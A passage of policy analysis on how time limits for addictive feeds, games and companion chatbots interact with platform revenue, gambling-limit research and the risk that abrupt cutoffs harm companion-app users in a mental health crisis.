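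A time cap also doesn't limit how much a company earns per minute. Suppose a feed shows 20 ads an hour and someone watches for 90 minutes a day, seeing 30 ads. A hard limit of 60 minutes reduces this to 20, but the company can get back to 30 by showing an ad every two minutes instead of every three. The user still gains half an hour a day. The company could also favour videos that lead to purchases over ones that only keep people watching. A system that learns from revenue data could make these changes by itself.

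This weakens the hopeful result from Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a time cap leads platforms to make their services less addictive. Platforms in that model earn money only from the time users spend. If they can also raise the revenue from each minute, a cap might replace an addictive feed with a shorter, more commercial one. That may still be an improvement, particularly for someone who was losing sleep. To find out, a regulator would need to track spending and advertising as well as hours.

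The gambling findings that apply best to feeds, games and companion chatbots are that people ignore limits they didn't ask for and can easily dismiss, and that companies that profit from use have little reason to make those limits work. The finding that few gamblers set limits applies less clearly. When researchers helped people set limits on their phones, most did so and kept them for months, perhaps because the limits were free, easy to set and not aimed at people with a problem.

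Cutting people off abruptly can also do harm on a companion app that it rarely does on a slot machine. De Freitas and his co-authors cite research showing that a small share of companion users tell the chatbot about a mental health crisis, and that the replies are often inadequate. A hard limit that ended such a conversation without any reply could be worse. The app would need an exception that connects the person to human help, and the company would have to prevent its software from using that exception to keep other users talking.
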